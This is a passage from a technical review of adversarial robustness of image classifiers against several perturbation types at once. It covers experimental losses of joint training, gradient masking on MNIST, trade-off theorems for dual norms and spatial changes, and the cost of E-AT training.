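| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and spatial | 71.0, 82.5 | 69.6, 75.2 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 65.2 |
| MNIST, L-infinity and spatial | 91.4, 94.6 | 89.6, 85.6 | 91.4 | 83.8 | 82.9 |

The MAX models fall 5.1, 5.3 and 7.6 points short of the ceiling. With 1,000 test images, each accuracy has a margin of error of two to three points, so a single five-point gap would be only moderately convincing. But the gap appears in all three comparisons, and AVG does slightly worse than MAX in each.

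The two CIFAR-10 losses are nearly equal but have different causes. Against L-infinity and L1 noise, 3.7 of the 5.1 points arise because the MAX model is less robust to L1 than the L1 specialist. The other 1.4 points come from images that survive the L1 attack but not the L-infinity attack. Against L-infinity noise and spatial changes, the MAX model nearly matches the L-infinity specialist, and 3.9 of the 5.3 points come from images that withstand the noise but not a rotation or shift. On MNIST, the joint model is less robust to spatial changes than to noise, although the spatial specialist is the more robust of the two specialists.

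Joint training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 little or not at all. The MAX model for the two norms classified 91.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 92.0% and 90.8% for the models trained against one norm each. The MAX model for noise and spatial changes also scored between the two models trained against only one of those attacks.

### The failure on MNIST with three norms

On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh measured accuracies of 91.1% for the L-infinity specialist, 78.5% for the L1 specialist and 71.8% for the L2 specialist, so the best possible union accuracy was 71.8%. MAX reached 52.4% and AVG 49.9%. This loss of about 20 points is by far the largest in their experiments, and much of it comes from gradient masking.

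The masking comes from brightness thresholds that the L-infinity specialist learned in its first layer. Nearly all of that layer's filters have very small weights, but three have one large weight each. Each of these three responds to the brightness x of a single pixel and outputs either max(0, α(x − 0.3)) or max(0, α(x − 0.7)), for some positive constant α. Nearly all MNIST pixels are fully black (0) or fully white (1). An L-infinity attack of radius 0.3 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to at least 0.7, so it never switches any of these filters on or off. The filters effectively erase the attacker's noise from the background. The remaining loss is rather flat but smooth, and PGD can still search it properly.

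L1 and L2 attacks can cross the filters' thresholds. With an L1 radius of 10, an attacker can turn ten black pixels white or push about thirty just past 0.3. With an L2 radius of 2, an attacker can turn four white or push about forty just past 0.3. PGD can't find these changes because the filters give it no gradient for choosing which of the hundreds of black pixels to brighten. Plots of the loss around a test image show it changing in steps.

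Attacks that don't use gradients don't have this problem. The Boundary Attack, for instance, starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while the model still misclassifies it. The table shows accuracy, in percent, under L2 attacks on MNIST. The last column counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every L2 attack in the test, including a third that isn't shown.

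| Model | PGD | Boundary Attack | All L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 specialist | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
| L-infinity specialist | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| AVG | 77.7 | 64.6 | 58.3 |
| MAX | 75.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 |

The L2 specialist looks less robust to L2 attacks than the other three models when only PGD is used, but more robust than all three under the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack is weaker than PGD against the specialist, as expected when gradients are informative, but much stronger than PGD against the other three.

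The AVG and MAX models learned the same kind of thresholding even though their training included L1 and L2 attacks. Those training attacks all followed gradients, so thresholding lowered the training loss for all three norms whether or not the model was robust. The L-infinity specialist has a lower loss against gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks than the L1 and L2 specialists do, although those specialists hold up much better against other attacks. Tramèr and Boneh took this as evidence against the earlier belief that training with a strong gradient-based attack prevents gradient masking. They suggested training on gradient-free attacks or extending provable defences to several perturbation types, and expected both to be demanding.

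Masking can't account for the whole loss, because the MAX model also lost accuracy against L-infinity attacks, where PGD works well. Its accuracy there fell to 71.7%, nearly twenty points below the specialist. Croce and Hein's SAT model did little better than these first models on MNIST in 2022, though it was tested against a different set of attacks.

### What the missing accuracy consists of

For the MAX model trained on L-infinity and L1 noise, only 6% of images survive exactly one of the two attacks. Many more would do so if the model had to choose between perturbation types image by image. With two types, this share is twice the difference between the published average accuracy (64.1%) and union accuracy (61.1%). About 61% of images survive both attacks and 33% fail under both, including the 9% that the model misclassifies even without an attack. If the failures were independent, only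 41% would survive both. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation. The overlap is weaker for noise and spatial changes on CIFAR-10, where 13% of images survive exactly one attack.

On CIFAR-10, the models perfectly fitted the attacked versions of their training images, so a lack of capacity can't be the main obstacle to robustness against several attacks. Tramèr and Boneh suspected that the models failed on new images because they had memorised the training images. If so, more training data should help more than a bigger network.

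Part of the loss was avoidable even without more data. The spatial attack in these experiments leaves black pixels where the rotated or shifted image no longer fills the frame. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a simple combined classifier could send images with those pixels to the spatial specialist and all others to the L-infinity specialist. On CIFAR-10 it would reach the best possible average accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 73.0% for the AVG model, even though AVG training is meant to maximize this average.

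The combined classifier wouldn't necessarily reach the best union accuracy, since its two specialists may fail on different images. It also relies on the empty border that the attack happens to leave, so filling that border with another colour would defeat it. But it shows that part of the measured loss is a failure of training. Some of the rest may be unavoidable, since Tramèr and Boneh also proved that no classifier can resist both types of perturbation on certain simple data distributions.

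### How the loss changes with the radii

The same comparison gives a similar result at the usual CIFAR-10 radii. Croce and Hein's weakest ResNet-18 specialist, the L-infinity one, scored 48.1%, and their MAX model had a union accuracy of 44.0%, about four points lower. This difference understates the lost robustness, because union accuracy mostly reflects the norm on which the model is weakest. Against L1 attacks, the MAX model scored 48.6% and the L1 specialist scored 59.5%, but union accuracy reflects almost none of that eleven-point gap.

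In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) tried to reduce the loss of robustness directly. Their method trains on the worse of the L1 and L-infinity attacks. For images that the model still classifies correctly under the L-infinity attack, an added term pulls the model's output on the L1 version towards its output on the L-infinity version. The method also mixes in the part of a non-adversarial weight update that points the same way as the adversarial update. With a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the best setting reached a union accuracy of 44.6%, averaged over five runs. That is 0.6 points above MAX, which is no more than the spread between runs, and about three points below the 47.4% that their L-infinity specialist reached.

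The loss almost disappears when the L-infinity radius shrinks to 2/255 and the other two radii stay the same. With these radii, Jiang and Singh reached 59.1% when training from scratch and 60.1% when starting from an L-infinity specialist. The L1 specialist, now the weakest of the three, had scored 59.5% in Croce and Hein's tests. The loss is small mostly because a change of 2/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of only 0.43. The L-infinity ball therefore fits inside the L2 ball of radius 0.5, and the model in effect has to resist attacks in only two norms. Any figure for the loss from joint robustness therefore holds only for the radii used to measure it.

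### Larger networks, more data and transformers

General progress on robust image classifiers hasn't removed the problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and found that their worst-case accuracy over several norms averaged 23.5 points below their L-infinity accuracy. The models were again weakest against L1 attacks. Models trained against the union of perturbation types do better, and the most useful evidence on scale comes from the larger networks that Jiang and Singh adapted from models trained only against L-infinity attacks. The figures are percentages, and the ImageNet radii are 4/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 255 for L1.

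| Data and network | Extra data in pre-training | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | No | 47.0 | 46.5 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 55.9 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 54.7 | 57.9 | 53.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | No | 25.1 | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S (transformer) | No | 35.7 | 30.0 | 29.1 |

Extra data seems to matter more than model size. When both were trained with extra data, the much deeper and wider WideResNet-70-16 scored only 0.4 points higher than the WideResNet-28-10. With E-AT, the WideResNet-28-10 reached 46.4% when Croce and Hein trained it from scratch on CIFAR-10 alone, but 47.9% or 50.5%, depending on the specialist, when it started from a specialist trained with extra data. Starting from a specialist may account for some of that gain. In Yan and colleagues' SGD runs, union accuracy fell as the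 convolutional networks grew.

A higher union accuracy doesn't mean a smaller loss, however, because extra data improves specialists too. Croce and Hein measured 65.6% accuracy under L-infinity attacks for a very large specialist trained on extra data. After its adaptation, the WideResNet-70-16 in the table had 54.7% accuracy against the same norm and 53.3% union accuracy. If that specialist is a fair comparison, the loss in L-infinity accuracy is about eleven points, compared with two or three for MAX on a ResNet-18. But the adaptation was brief, and full joint training at that scale might lose less.

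Synthetic images have helped against attacks in a single norm. *S2O* (2026) lists a WideResNet-28-10 that reached 61.0% accuracy against L-infinity attacks with a million images from a diffusion model. Without synthetic images, the best result it lists for the similar WideResNet-34-10 is 56.2%. The paper itself proposes a penalty that discourages correlations between a network's weights, motivated by a bound on the difference between training and test error. In L-infinity training on a ResNet-18, the penalty cut that difference from 9.6 points to as little as 5.1, but partly by lowering training accuracy, and the setting with the smallest difference didn't have the best test accuracy.

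When *S2O* added the penalty to Jiang and Singh's method, union accuracy rose from 59.1% to 59.9% with the small L-infinity radius, and from 37.1% to 37.5% with the usual L-infinity radius and an L2 radius of 1.5. These gains are so small that they could be due to chance. The multi-norm test used no synthetic images, so it is still unknown whether such images would narrow the gap to the specialists.

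The evidence on transformers is mixed. On ImageNet, the XCiT-S transformer scored eight points higher than the ResNet-50 in union accuracy, but it also scored ten points higher against L-infinity alone, so its advantage may have little to do with handling several norms. On CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues' vision transformers did clearly worse than their ResNet-18.

A theoretical result from 2026 offers a reason why more data should help transformers. Benign overfitting means that a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data, which Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 models failed to do. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, studied a simplified two-layer transformer on artificial images in which one patch holds the signal and the rest hold noise. Let μ be the signal, d the dimension of a patch, SNR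 the signal-to-noise ratio and τ the L2 radius of the attack on each patch. If the number of training images times SNR² is large enough and τ is sufficiently small compared with the length of μ, adversarial training drives the training loss close to zero, and the robust test error is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\, d\, \mathrm{SNR}^2 \big(1 - \tau/\|\mu\|_2\big)^2\Big)$$

for some constant C. Once τ reaches the length of μ, no classifier can have a robust error below 25%.

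Zhang and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, using noisy versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was lower than with a single norm, but it rose with more training images (up to 6,000 for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10) and with less noise. This fits the idea that the lost robustness is largely a generalisation problem.

The theory covers several norms by replacing each L1 or L-infinity ball with an L2 ball large enough to contain it. On a whole CIFAR-10 image, an L2 ball that contains every L1 attack of radius 12 needs a radius of about 3.5, seven times the usual L2 radius. The theorem treats several norms as one larger attack and leaves out any conflict between them. The experiments don't measure that conflict either, because they include no models trained only against L1 or only against L-infinity attacks.

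## When must robustness to one type cost robustness to another?

Better training can recover part of the robustness that joint models lose. A loss is unavoidable only if no classifier could do better, whatever its architecture or amount of training data. To show that such losses exist, Tramèr and Boneh analysed a classification task simple enough to solve exactly.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

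The task has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of one strong feature, x₀, and d weak features:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \quad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}.$$

Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, and α is a positive constant. All the features are independent given the label. Tsipras and colleagues had devised this distribution to study the conflict between clean and robust accuracy.

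Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.02, and the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. The table shows how two simple classifiers do against an L-infinity attack of radius 2η, or 0.04, and an L1 attack of radius 2.

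| Classifier | Clean | L-infinity | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The L-infinity attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature but can move every weak feature by 0.04 towards the wrong label. This takes the mean of the sum from 200 to −200. The L1 attacker can change the sum by only 2, which hardly matters, but it can instead use its whole budget to move the strong feature from 1 to −1.

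Each classifier withstands one attack and fails completely against the other. Theorem 1 in Tramèr and Boneh's paper states that no classifier f can do well against both:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f;\, S_\infty, S_1) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if every classifier has an average risk of at least 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of classes. This definition works for two balanced classes. A classifier that always answers +1 then has an error rate of 1/2 under both attacks, so no classifier has a lower average or union risk when the two types are mutually exclusive. With ten balanced classes, though, a constant answer is wrong 90% of the time, so an average risk of 1/10 would be an excellent result rather than a sign of conflict.

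### Why the two error rates sum to at least one

The proof uses only two attacks. The L-infinity attack shifts every weak feature by −2yη, which changes its mean from yη to −yη, so the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The L1 attack does the same to the strong feature by replacing x₀ with −x₀. The two attacks and two labels give four cases.

| True label | Attack | Strong feature looks like | Weak features look like |
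|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | L-infinity | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | L1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | L-infinity | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | L1 | −1 | +1 |

The top two rows have the same distribution of inputs but opposite true labels, and so do the bottom two. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on inputs like those in the top two rows, and b the probability that it answers +1 on inputs like those in the bottom two. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

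$$A_\infty = \tfrac12 a + \tfrac12(1-b), \qquad A_1 = \tfrac12 b + \tfrac12(1-a),$$

and these always sum to 1. An attacker who picks the worst allowed change for each input can only lower them further. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 1, and their average is at least 1/2.

The strong-feature classifier does better against the fixed attacks than in the worst case. If the L1 attacker always flips x₀, the classifier is still right on the 5% of inputs where x₀ was already misleading, so its accuracies under the two fixed attacks, 95% and 5%, sum to 100%. An attacker who leaves those inputs unchanged and flips x₀ on the rest reduces its L1 accuracy to zero.

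The proof makes no assumption about the classifier, so a larger network or better training can't avoid the conflict. But the conflict depends on the radii. If the L-infinity radius in the example falls from 0.04 to 0.01, the attacker can reduce the mean of the weak sum only from 200 to 100. The weak-feature classifier then keeps 84% accuracy even when the attacker may choose between the two norms, so robustness to one no longer costs robustness to the other.

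### Other pairs of norms

Tramèr and Boneh extend the argument to other pairs of dual norms. The Lp and Lq norms are dual if 1/p + 1/q = 1, as L1 and L-infinity are. Flipping the strong feature takes a change of length 2 in any norm, but the length of the change that flips all the weak features varies greatly with the norm. These are the lengths for the example with 10,000 weak features.

| Norm | Flip the strong feature | Flip all the weak features |
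|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 400 |
| L4/3 | 2 | 40 |
| L2 | 2 | 4 |
| L4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| L-infinity | 2 | 0.04 |

For p below 2, the length of the weak-feature change grows with the number of features d as d^(1/p − 1/2) in the Lp norm and shrinks at the same rate in the dual norm, Lq. With enough features, it is therefore safer to rely on the weak features against Lp attacks and on the strong feature against Lq attacks. In L2, which is its own dual, the length does not depend on the number of features.

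Demontis and colleagues had earlier shown a trade-off between dual norms for linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. An L-infinity attacker can change the score by up to the radius times the sum of the absolute weights, and an L1 attacker by up to the radius times the largest absolute weight. Spreading the weight over many features keeps the largest weight small but makes the sum large. Theorem 1 shows that non-linear classifiers can't avoid this trade-off on this distribution either.

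### Noise against rotations and shifts

For spatial changes, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features on a grid and draw x₀ from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. They model a small rotation or shift as swapping x₀ with the feature in one of N nearby positions, including its own. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. Swapping weak features with each other would achieve nothing because they all follow the same distribution.

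A classifier can resist the swaps by ignoring all N positions and adding up the other weak features, but L-infinity noise then defeats it. If it relies on x₀ instead, it resists the noise but a swap can mislead it. Theorem 2 states that every classifier has

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f;\, S_\infty, S_{\text{RT}}) \ge \tfrac12 - O(1/\sqrt{N}),$$

where S_RT is the set of allowed swaps. The bound approaches 1/2 as the attacker can reach more positions.

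The L-infinity half of the proof is the same as before. The other half shows that a swap can make the strong feature look as if it came from the opposite label. This is possible because the weak features vary so much. Suppose the label is +1, α is 2, x₀ is close to 1, and there are 10,000 weak features. About eleven of the 48 neighbours will then lie between −1.5 and −0.5 by chance. The attacker can swap one of them with the strong feature, whose value of about 1 isn't unusual among the weak features.

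To make this precise, Tramèr and Boneh imagine the attack in two stages. A random swap hides x₀ among the N positions, and the result is almost indistinguishable from an input in which every feature is weak. This holds whichever label x₀ came from. The attacker can therefore reverse the swap as if x₀ had come from the opposite label. Each stage changes the distribution of inputs by O(1/√N) from its ideal form, so the two accuracies sum to at most 1 + O(1/√N). (The last line of the published proof has a minus sign there, but the derivation gives a plus.)

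They also estimated the bound numerically for N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. One classifier has an error rate of at most 8% against L-infinity noise, and another has at most 5% against the swaps. But any single classifier has an average error rate of at least about 42.5% over the two attacks.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, studied random rotations and shifts, which are more common in practice than ones an attacker picks. They kept the strong feature fixed but gave the weak features a pattern. Feature t has mean 2cₜy/√d, where the signs cₜ come from an error-correcting code, so a circular shift of the weak features misaligns the pattern. The most accurate classifier for unshifted inputs is right at least 97% of the time, but on shifted inputs its accuracy is at most 85%. For L-infinity attacks of radius 4/√d, their theorem amounts to

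$$A_\infty \le 1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\, A_{\text{spatial}},$$

where p is the probability that the strong feature matches the label, and A_spatial is accuracy after a random shift.

This conflict is much weaker than Tramèr and Boneh's. A classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature is correct with probability p under either kind of change, which meets the bound exactly. With p = 0.95, it therefore has 95% accuracy against both. The theorem matters more when the strong feature is unreliable. With p = 0.7, the same classifier has 70% accuracy against both, and any classifier with 97% spatial accuracy would have at most 58% accuracy against L-infinity attacks. Kamath and colleagues prove the theorem by applying the known trade-off between clean and robust accuracy to each shifted version of the data. The conflict is thus mostly between accuracy and L-infinity robustness, with shifted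 inputs in place of the usual clean ones.

### Concentric spheres

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had already compared norms geometrically in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018). Their data lie on two concentric spheres, one for each class. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had used this task because researchers can describe both the data and a model's learned boundary exactly. Several of its models classified most random points correctly, but those points lay close to misclassified ones.

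For each norm, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider the boundary whose points are equally far from the two classes. Under L2, it is the sphere halfway between them. To find a point on the L-infinity boundary, they rest a cube on the north pole of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its far corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is then equally far from both spheres in the L-infinity norm. If the spheres have radii r₁ and r₂ in a space of n dimensions, the centre lies above the pole at a distance of

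$$\Delta = \frac{-2r_1 + \sqrt{r_1^2 + 3r_2^2 + n(r_2^2 - r_1^2)}}{n+3}.$$

The corners of a high-dimensional cube are much farther from its centre than its faces are, so the cube can't grow much before it touches the outer sphere. With radii 1 and 3, Δ is 0.26 in 100 dimensions and 0.028 in 10,000, while the halfway sphere is at a distance of 1 in both cases. A classifier that learns the L-infinity boundary may therefore be very easy to fool with an L2 attack near the pole.

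Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that, in general, no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. But in their example, the two norms don't conflict if the aim is to protect every point up to a fixed radius. In 100 dimensions, the smallest L-infinity distance between the two spheres is 2/√100, or 0.2, so no classifier can protect every point at a radius above 0.1. The halfway sphere is at an L2 distance of 1 from both classes. Because a vector's L-infinity length is at least a tenth of its L2 length, the halfway sphere is also at least 0.1 from both classes in L-infinity. It therefore protects every point up to the best possible radius in both norms. A conflict can arise only at larger L-infinity radii, where the designer has to choose which points to leave unprotected.

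The result shows that a model can be fragile under L2 because it fits the L-infinity boundary well. Schott and colleagues had reported that Mądry and colleagues' L-infinity model fell to 35% accuracy under L2 attacks on MNIST, and called this overfitting to the L-infinity metric. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that the model had done exactly what it was trained to do, and that Schott and colleagues' own models were just as uneven. One kept 80% accuracy under L2 attacks and 8% under L-infinity attacks, and another kept 39% under L2 and 77% under L-infinity.

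### When one classifier can resist both

Small changes to the set-up of Theorem 1 make joint robustness possible. In an appendix, Tramèr and Boneh reduce the L-infinity radius from 2η to 1.5η, raise the L1 radius from 2 to 3, and let the strong feature match the label 97.7% of the time. The L-infinity attacker can now push the weak features past zero but can't make them look fully like those of the opposite label. With α = 2, the classifier

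$$f(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(3\,\operatorname{sign}(x_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tfrac{2}{\sqrt d}\, x_i\Big)$$

is right about 99% of the time on clean inputs. The weak features contribute 4 to the score on average, in the direction of the true label, with a standard deviation of 2. The strong feature usually adds 3. An L-infinity attack can take away 6, so the answer stays correct if the weak features contribute more than 3. An L1 attack can turn the strong feature's 3 into −3, but the weights on the weak features are so small that the rest of its budget does little. The answer again survives if the weak features contribute slightly more than 3.

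Tramèr and Boneh calculate a union accuracy of at least 65% for 200 or more weak features. They assume the L1 attacker uses 2 units of its budget to move x₀ from 1 to −1, but a little over 1 unit is enough to change its sign. With that correction, the union accuracy is about 67% for 10,000 weak features but just under 63% for 200.

The inner sign function is essential because it limits how much an attacker can gain by changing x₀. A linear classifier can't do better than chance at these radii. If it resisted both attacks, it would also resist a blend of them, but here a blend can erase all information about the label.

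Linearity also matters in a result on shifts. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that give the same answer however far an image moves sideways, with pixels that leave one edge returning at the other. They proved that if such a classifier is linear, its margin, the distance from its decision boundary to the data, can depend only on the images' overall brightness. For example, two classes of grey images with 10,000 pixels might differ only in a single pixel, anywhere in the image, that is brighter by 1 in one class and darker by 1 in the other. That pixel barely affects the overall brightness, so an L2 change of 1/√10,000, or 0.01, is enough to reach the boundary.

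A non-linear rule that finds the most extreme pixel and checks whether it is bright or dark is also shift-invariant, and fooling it takes an L2 change of about 0.71. However, training might not find such a rule. Singla and colleagues also showed that shift-invariant neural networks produce linear decision boundaries in some simple cases.

### Learning against many or unknown perturbations

Theorems 1 and 2 limit how well the best possible classifier can do. Learning theory instead studies how much data a learner needs to get close to the best classifier in a given family. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2018) proves bounds for an attacker who has a finite number k of possible changes for each input. The changes needn't be small in any norm, so they can mix noise, rotations and any other kind of perturbation.

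A standard counting argument shows that the data requirement depends on k only through log k. The VC dimension v of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. With m training inputs and k changes to each, there are mk points, which the family can label in at most about (mk)^v ways. The data requirement grows with the logarithm of that number, v log(mk). Merging three perturbation types with equally many changes triples k, which adds only v log 3, or about 1.1v, to the logarithm.

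The number of perturbations within a single type can matter far more than the number of types. A grid of 12 rotation angles and 25 shifts contains 300 perturbations, and the natural logarithm of 300 is 5.7. An L-infinity attack of radius 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can give each of 3,072 values up to 17 settings. The logarithm of 17^3,072 is about 8,700, and adding the 300 spatial perturbations to the count barely changes it. Bounds based on this logarithm are too loose to predict a real network's accuracy, but they give no reason to expect that a union of types needs much more data than its largest member.

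A defender may not know which changes an attacker can make. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that the sets people care about are abstract, such as all images that look the same to the human eye. A learner might have access to such a set only through an attack that reports mistakes. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) shows that a learner with only this access and an ordinary learning algorithm can't avoid an overhead that grows in proportion to the number of allowed changes. The paper therefore uses online learners, which make at most a fixed number of mistakes on any sequence of consistently labelled examples. If every successful attack is added as a training example, each one uses up one of those mistakes, so the attacks must eventually stop succeeding.

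*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) also gives a lower bound on the number of attacks the learner needs. In its construction, the attacker's perturbation set depends on a hidden threshold, and each attack rules out, on average, at most three quarters of the remaining candidate thresholds. With 1,024 candidates, the learner needs at least about five attacks.

These guarantees for unknown sets assume a perfect attack, one that always finds a mistake if there is one. On MNIST, PGD was far from perfect because of gradient masking. The theory shows that a learner with a perfect attack doesn't need a description of the perturbation types in advance, but it doesn't show how to carry out the difficult search for mistakes.

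### From toy distributions to photographs

Conflicts between perturbation types are much milder on real images than on Tramèr and Boneh's toy task. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) trained models on whichever was worse, an L-infinity attack or a rotation with translation, and compared them with models trained on only one of the two. The table compares their results with the numerical estimate for Theorem 2. The figures are error rates in percent, averaged over the two attack types.

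| Task | Two specialists | One joint classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Toy task, 49 positions | at most 6.5 | at least about 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| MNIST | 4.9 | 6.3 |

The joint model's extra error is at least 36 points on the toy task but 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on MNIST. On MNIST, its union accuracy of 91.3% is 1.5 points below that of the weaker specialist. In Tramèr and Boneh's version of this comparison, their model fell 7.6 points short. The two sets of attacks aren't identical, but the smaller gap suggests that much of the earlier loss came from training.

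The measured conflict is stronger with larger rotations, though part of it again depends on how the model is trained. Kamath and colleagues trained a VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and tested it against L-infinity attacks of radius 8/255 and random rotations of up to 180 degrees. The results are accuracies in percent.

| Training | L-infinity | Rotated | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
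| Ordinary, on rotated images | 0.0 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| Adversarial, on unrotated images | 44.9 | 33.1 | 80.1 |
| Adversarial, on rotated images | 32.8 | 53.7 | 54.6 |
| Ordinary on rotated images, then a gradual adversarial schedule | 37.2 | 63.0 | 66.6 |

The gradual schedule increases both the rotation range and the L-infinity radius each time the learning rate drops. It did better than plain adversarial training on rotated images in all three columns, so the plain method had not reached the limit of what one network can do. The network trained with the gradual schedule was still less accurate than the specialists, by about eight points against L-infinity noise for the adversarial specialist and about 21 points on rotated images for the rotation specialist. The order of training also mattered. When Kamath and colleagues trained a network adversarially and then retrained it on rotated images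 without attacks, its L-infinity accuracy fell to zero.

Human vision is the best reason to doubt that this remaining loss is unavoidable. Someone who recognises a frog will still recognise it after a slight rotation, under faint noise or with a few altered pixels, so there is a classifier that resists all of these changes. No such classifier is possible on the toy task, because the two attacks produce identical inputs with opposite labels.

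Tramèr and Boneh suggest that current models rely on superficial image statistics that share some properties of their distribution, though they don't claim that natural images follow it. For instance, a network might combine thousands of faint texture cues that L-infinity noise can reverse, even though the object's shape would be a more robust cue. The theorem would then describe the features the network has learned, and it might not apply to a network that learned different ones.

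Training accuracy can't show which explanation is right. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 models have perfect training accuracy under attack, but a flexible enough model could also achieve this on the toy task, where the two kinds of robustness conflict. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs in that task are typically about 141 apart in L2 distance, while the attacks in the proof of Theorem 1 move an input by at most 4. The model could therefore memorise each training input along with all the allowed changes around it, but its average accuracy on new inputs under the two attacks would still be at most 50%.

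## How cheaply can robustness to several norms be obtained?

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack. With ten attack steps per image, each model update takes ten gradient computations to build the altered image and one to learn from it. MAX runs three attacks per image, which raises the count from 11 to 31. The largest reductions so far have come from dropping one of the norms and from starting with a model already robust to attacks in another.

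### Why training can leave out L2

Croce and Hein based extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT) on the premise that a model robust to L1 and L-infinity attacks is also robust to L2 attacks. How far this holds depends on the shape of the model's decision boundary.

Suppose a model resists every change inside either the L1 ball of radius 12 or the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, and may fail on anything outside both. In L2 terms, the shortest change that escapes both balls moves one of the 3,072 values just past 8/255 and spreads the rest of the L1 budget evenly, so that each of the others moves by about 1/255. With d values in the image, its length is

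$$\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}} \approx 0.22.$$

The largest L2 ball inside the union therefore has a radius of about 0.22, less than half the usual 0.5.

If an affine classifier (a linear classifier with a constant added to its score) is robust to perturbations in each of two norm balls, it is also robust to perturbations in their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of points in the two balls. This is because if two perturbations both leave the score on the correct side of the threshold, so does any weighted average of them.

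A short calculation gives the size of the L2 ball inside the hull. Let w be the list of weights and m the amount by which the score clears the threshold. An L1 attacker can lower the score by at most ε₁‖w‖∞, an L-infinity attacker by ε∞‖w‖₁ and an L2 attacker by ε₂‖w‖₂. If the first two amounts are both below m, then

$$\|w\|_2 \le \sqrt{\|w\|_1\,\|w\|_\infty} < \frac{m}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1\,\epsilon_\infty}},$$

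so no L2 attack of radius √(ε₁ε∞) can change the answer. For CIFAR-10 this is √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61, which is comfortably above 0.5. The exact radius, from a theorem that Croce and Hein had proved in 2020, is

$$\frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}},$$

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. The ratio here is 382.5, and the hardest case is a classifier with equal weight on 382 values, half as much on one more and none on the rest. (Croce and Hein print the radius as 0.6178, but their formula gives 0.6138.)

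The result is only a conjecture for deep networks. Typical networks are piecewise affine, meaning the space of possible images divides into regions and the network is affine within each. The theorem's guarantee does not hold when an attack crosses from one region into another, which can happen in these networks.

Croce and Hein tested the conjecture by fine-tuning an L-infinity specialist with several pairs of radii, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. The product of the two radii was the same for each pair, which kept the L2 ball inside the hull about the same size, while the radius of the L2 ball inside the union grew from about 0.13 to more than 0.4. The models' accuracy against L2 attacks of increasing size was nearly the same for every pair, as expected from the size of the ball inside the hull. A network trained from scratch with E-AT was also about as robust to L2 attacks as networks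 trained on those attacks.

The theorem also suggests that E-AT should be less robust to L2 attacks when the test radius exceeds that of the L2 ball inside the hull. This is the case on MNIST, where radii of 0.3 for L-infinity and 10 for L1 give an L2 ball of radius about 1.7, but the tests use 2. E-AT models averaged 56.4% accuracy against L2 attacks there, compared with 65.7% for SAT, and their union accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 53.9%. To address this, Croce and Hein fine-tuned a model trained only for L2 robustness, using E-AT at slightly larger radii, 0.33 and 14, for which the hull contains an L2 ball of radius 2.16. After five epochs, the average union accuracy was 56.2%.

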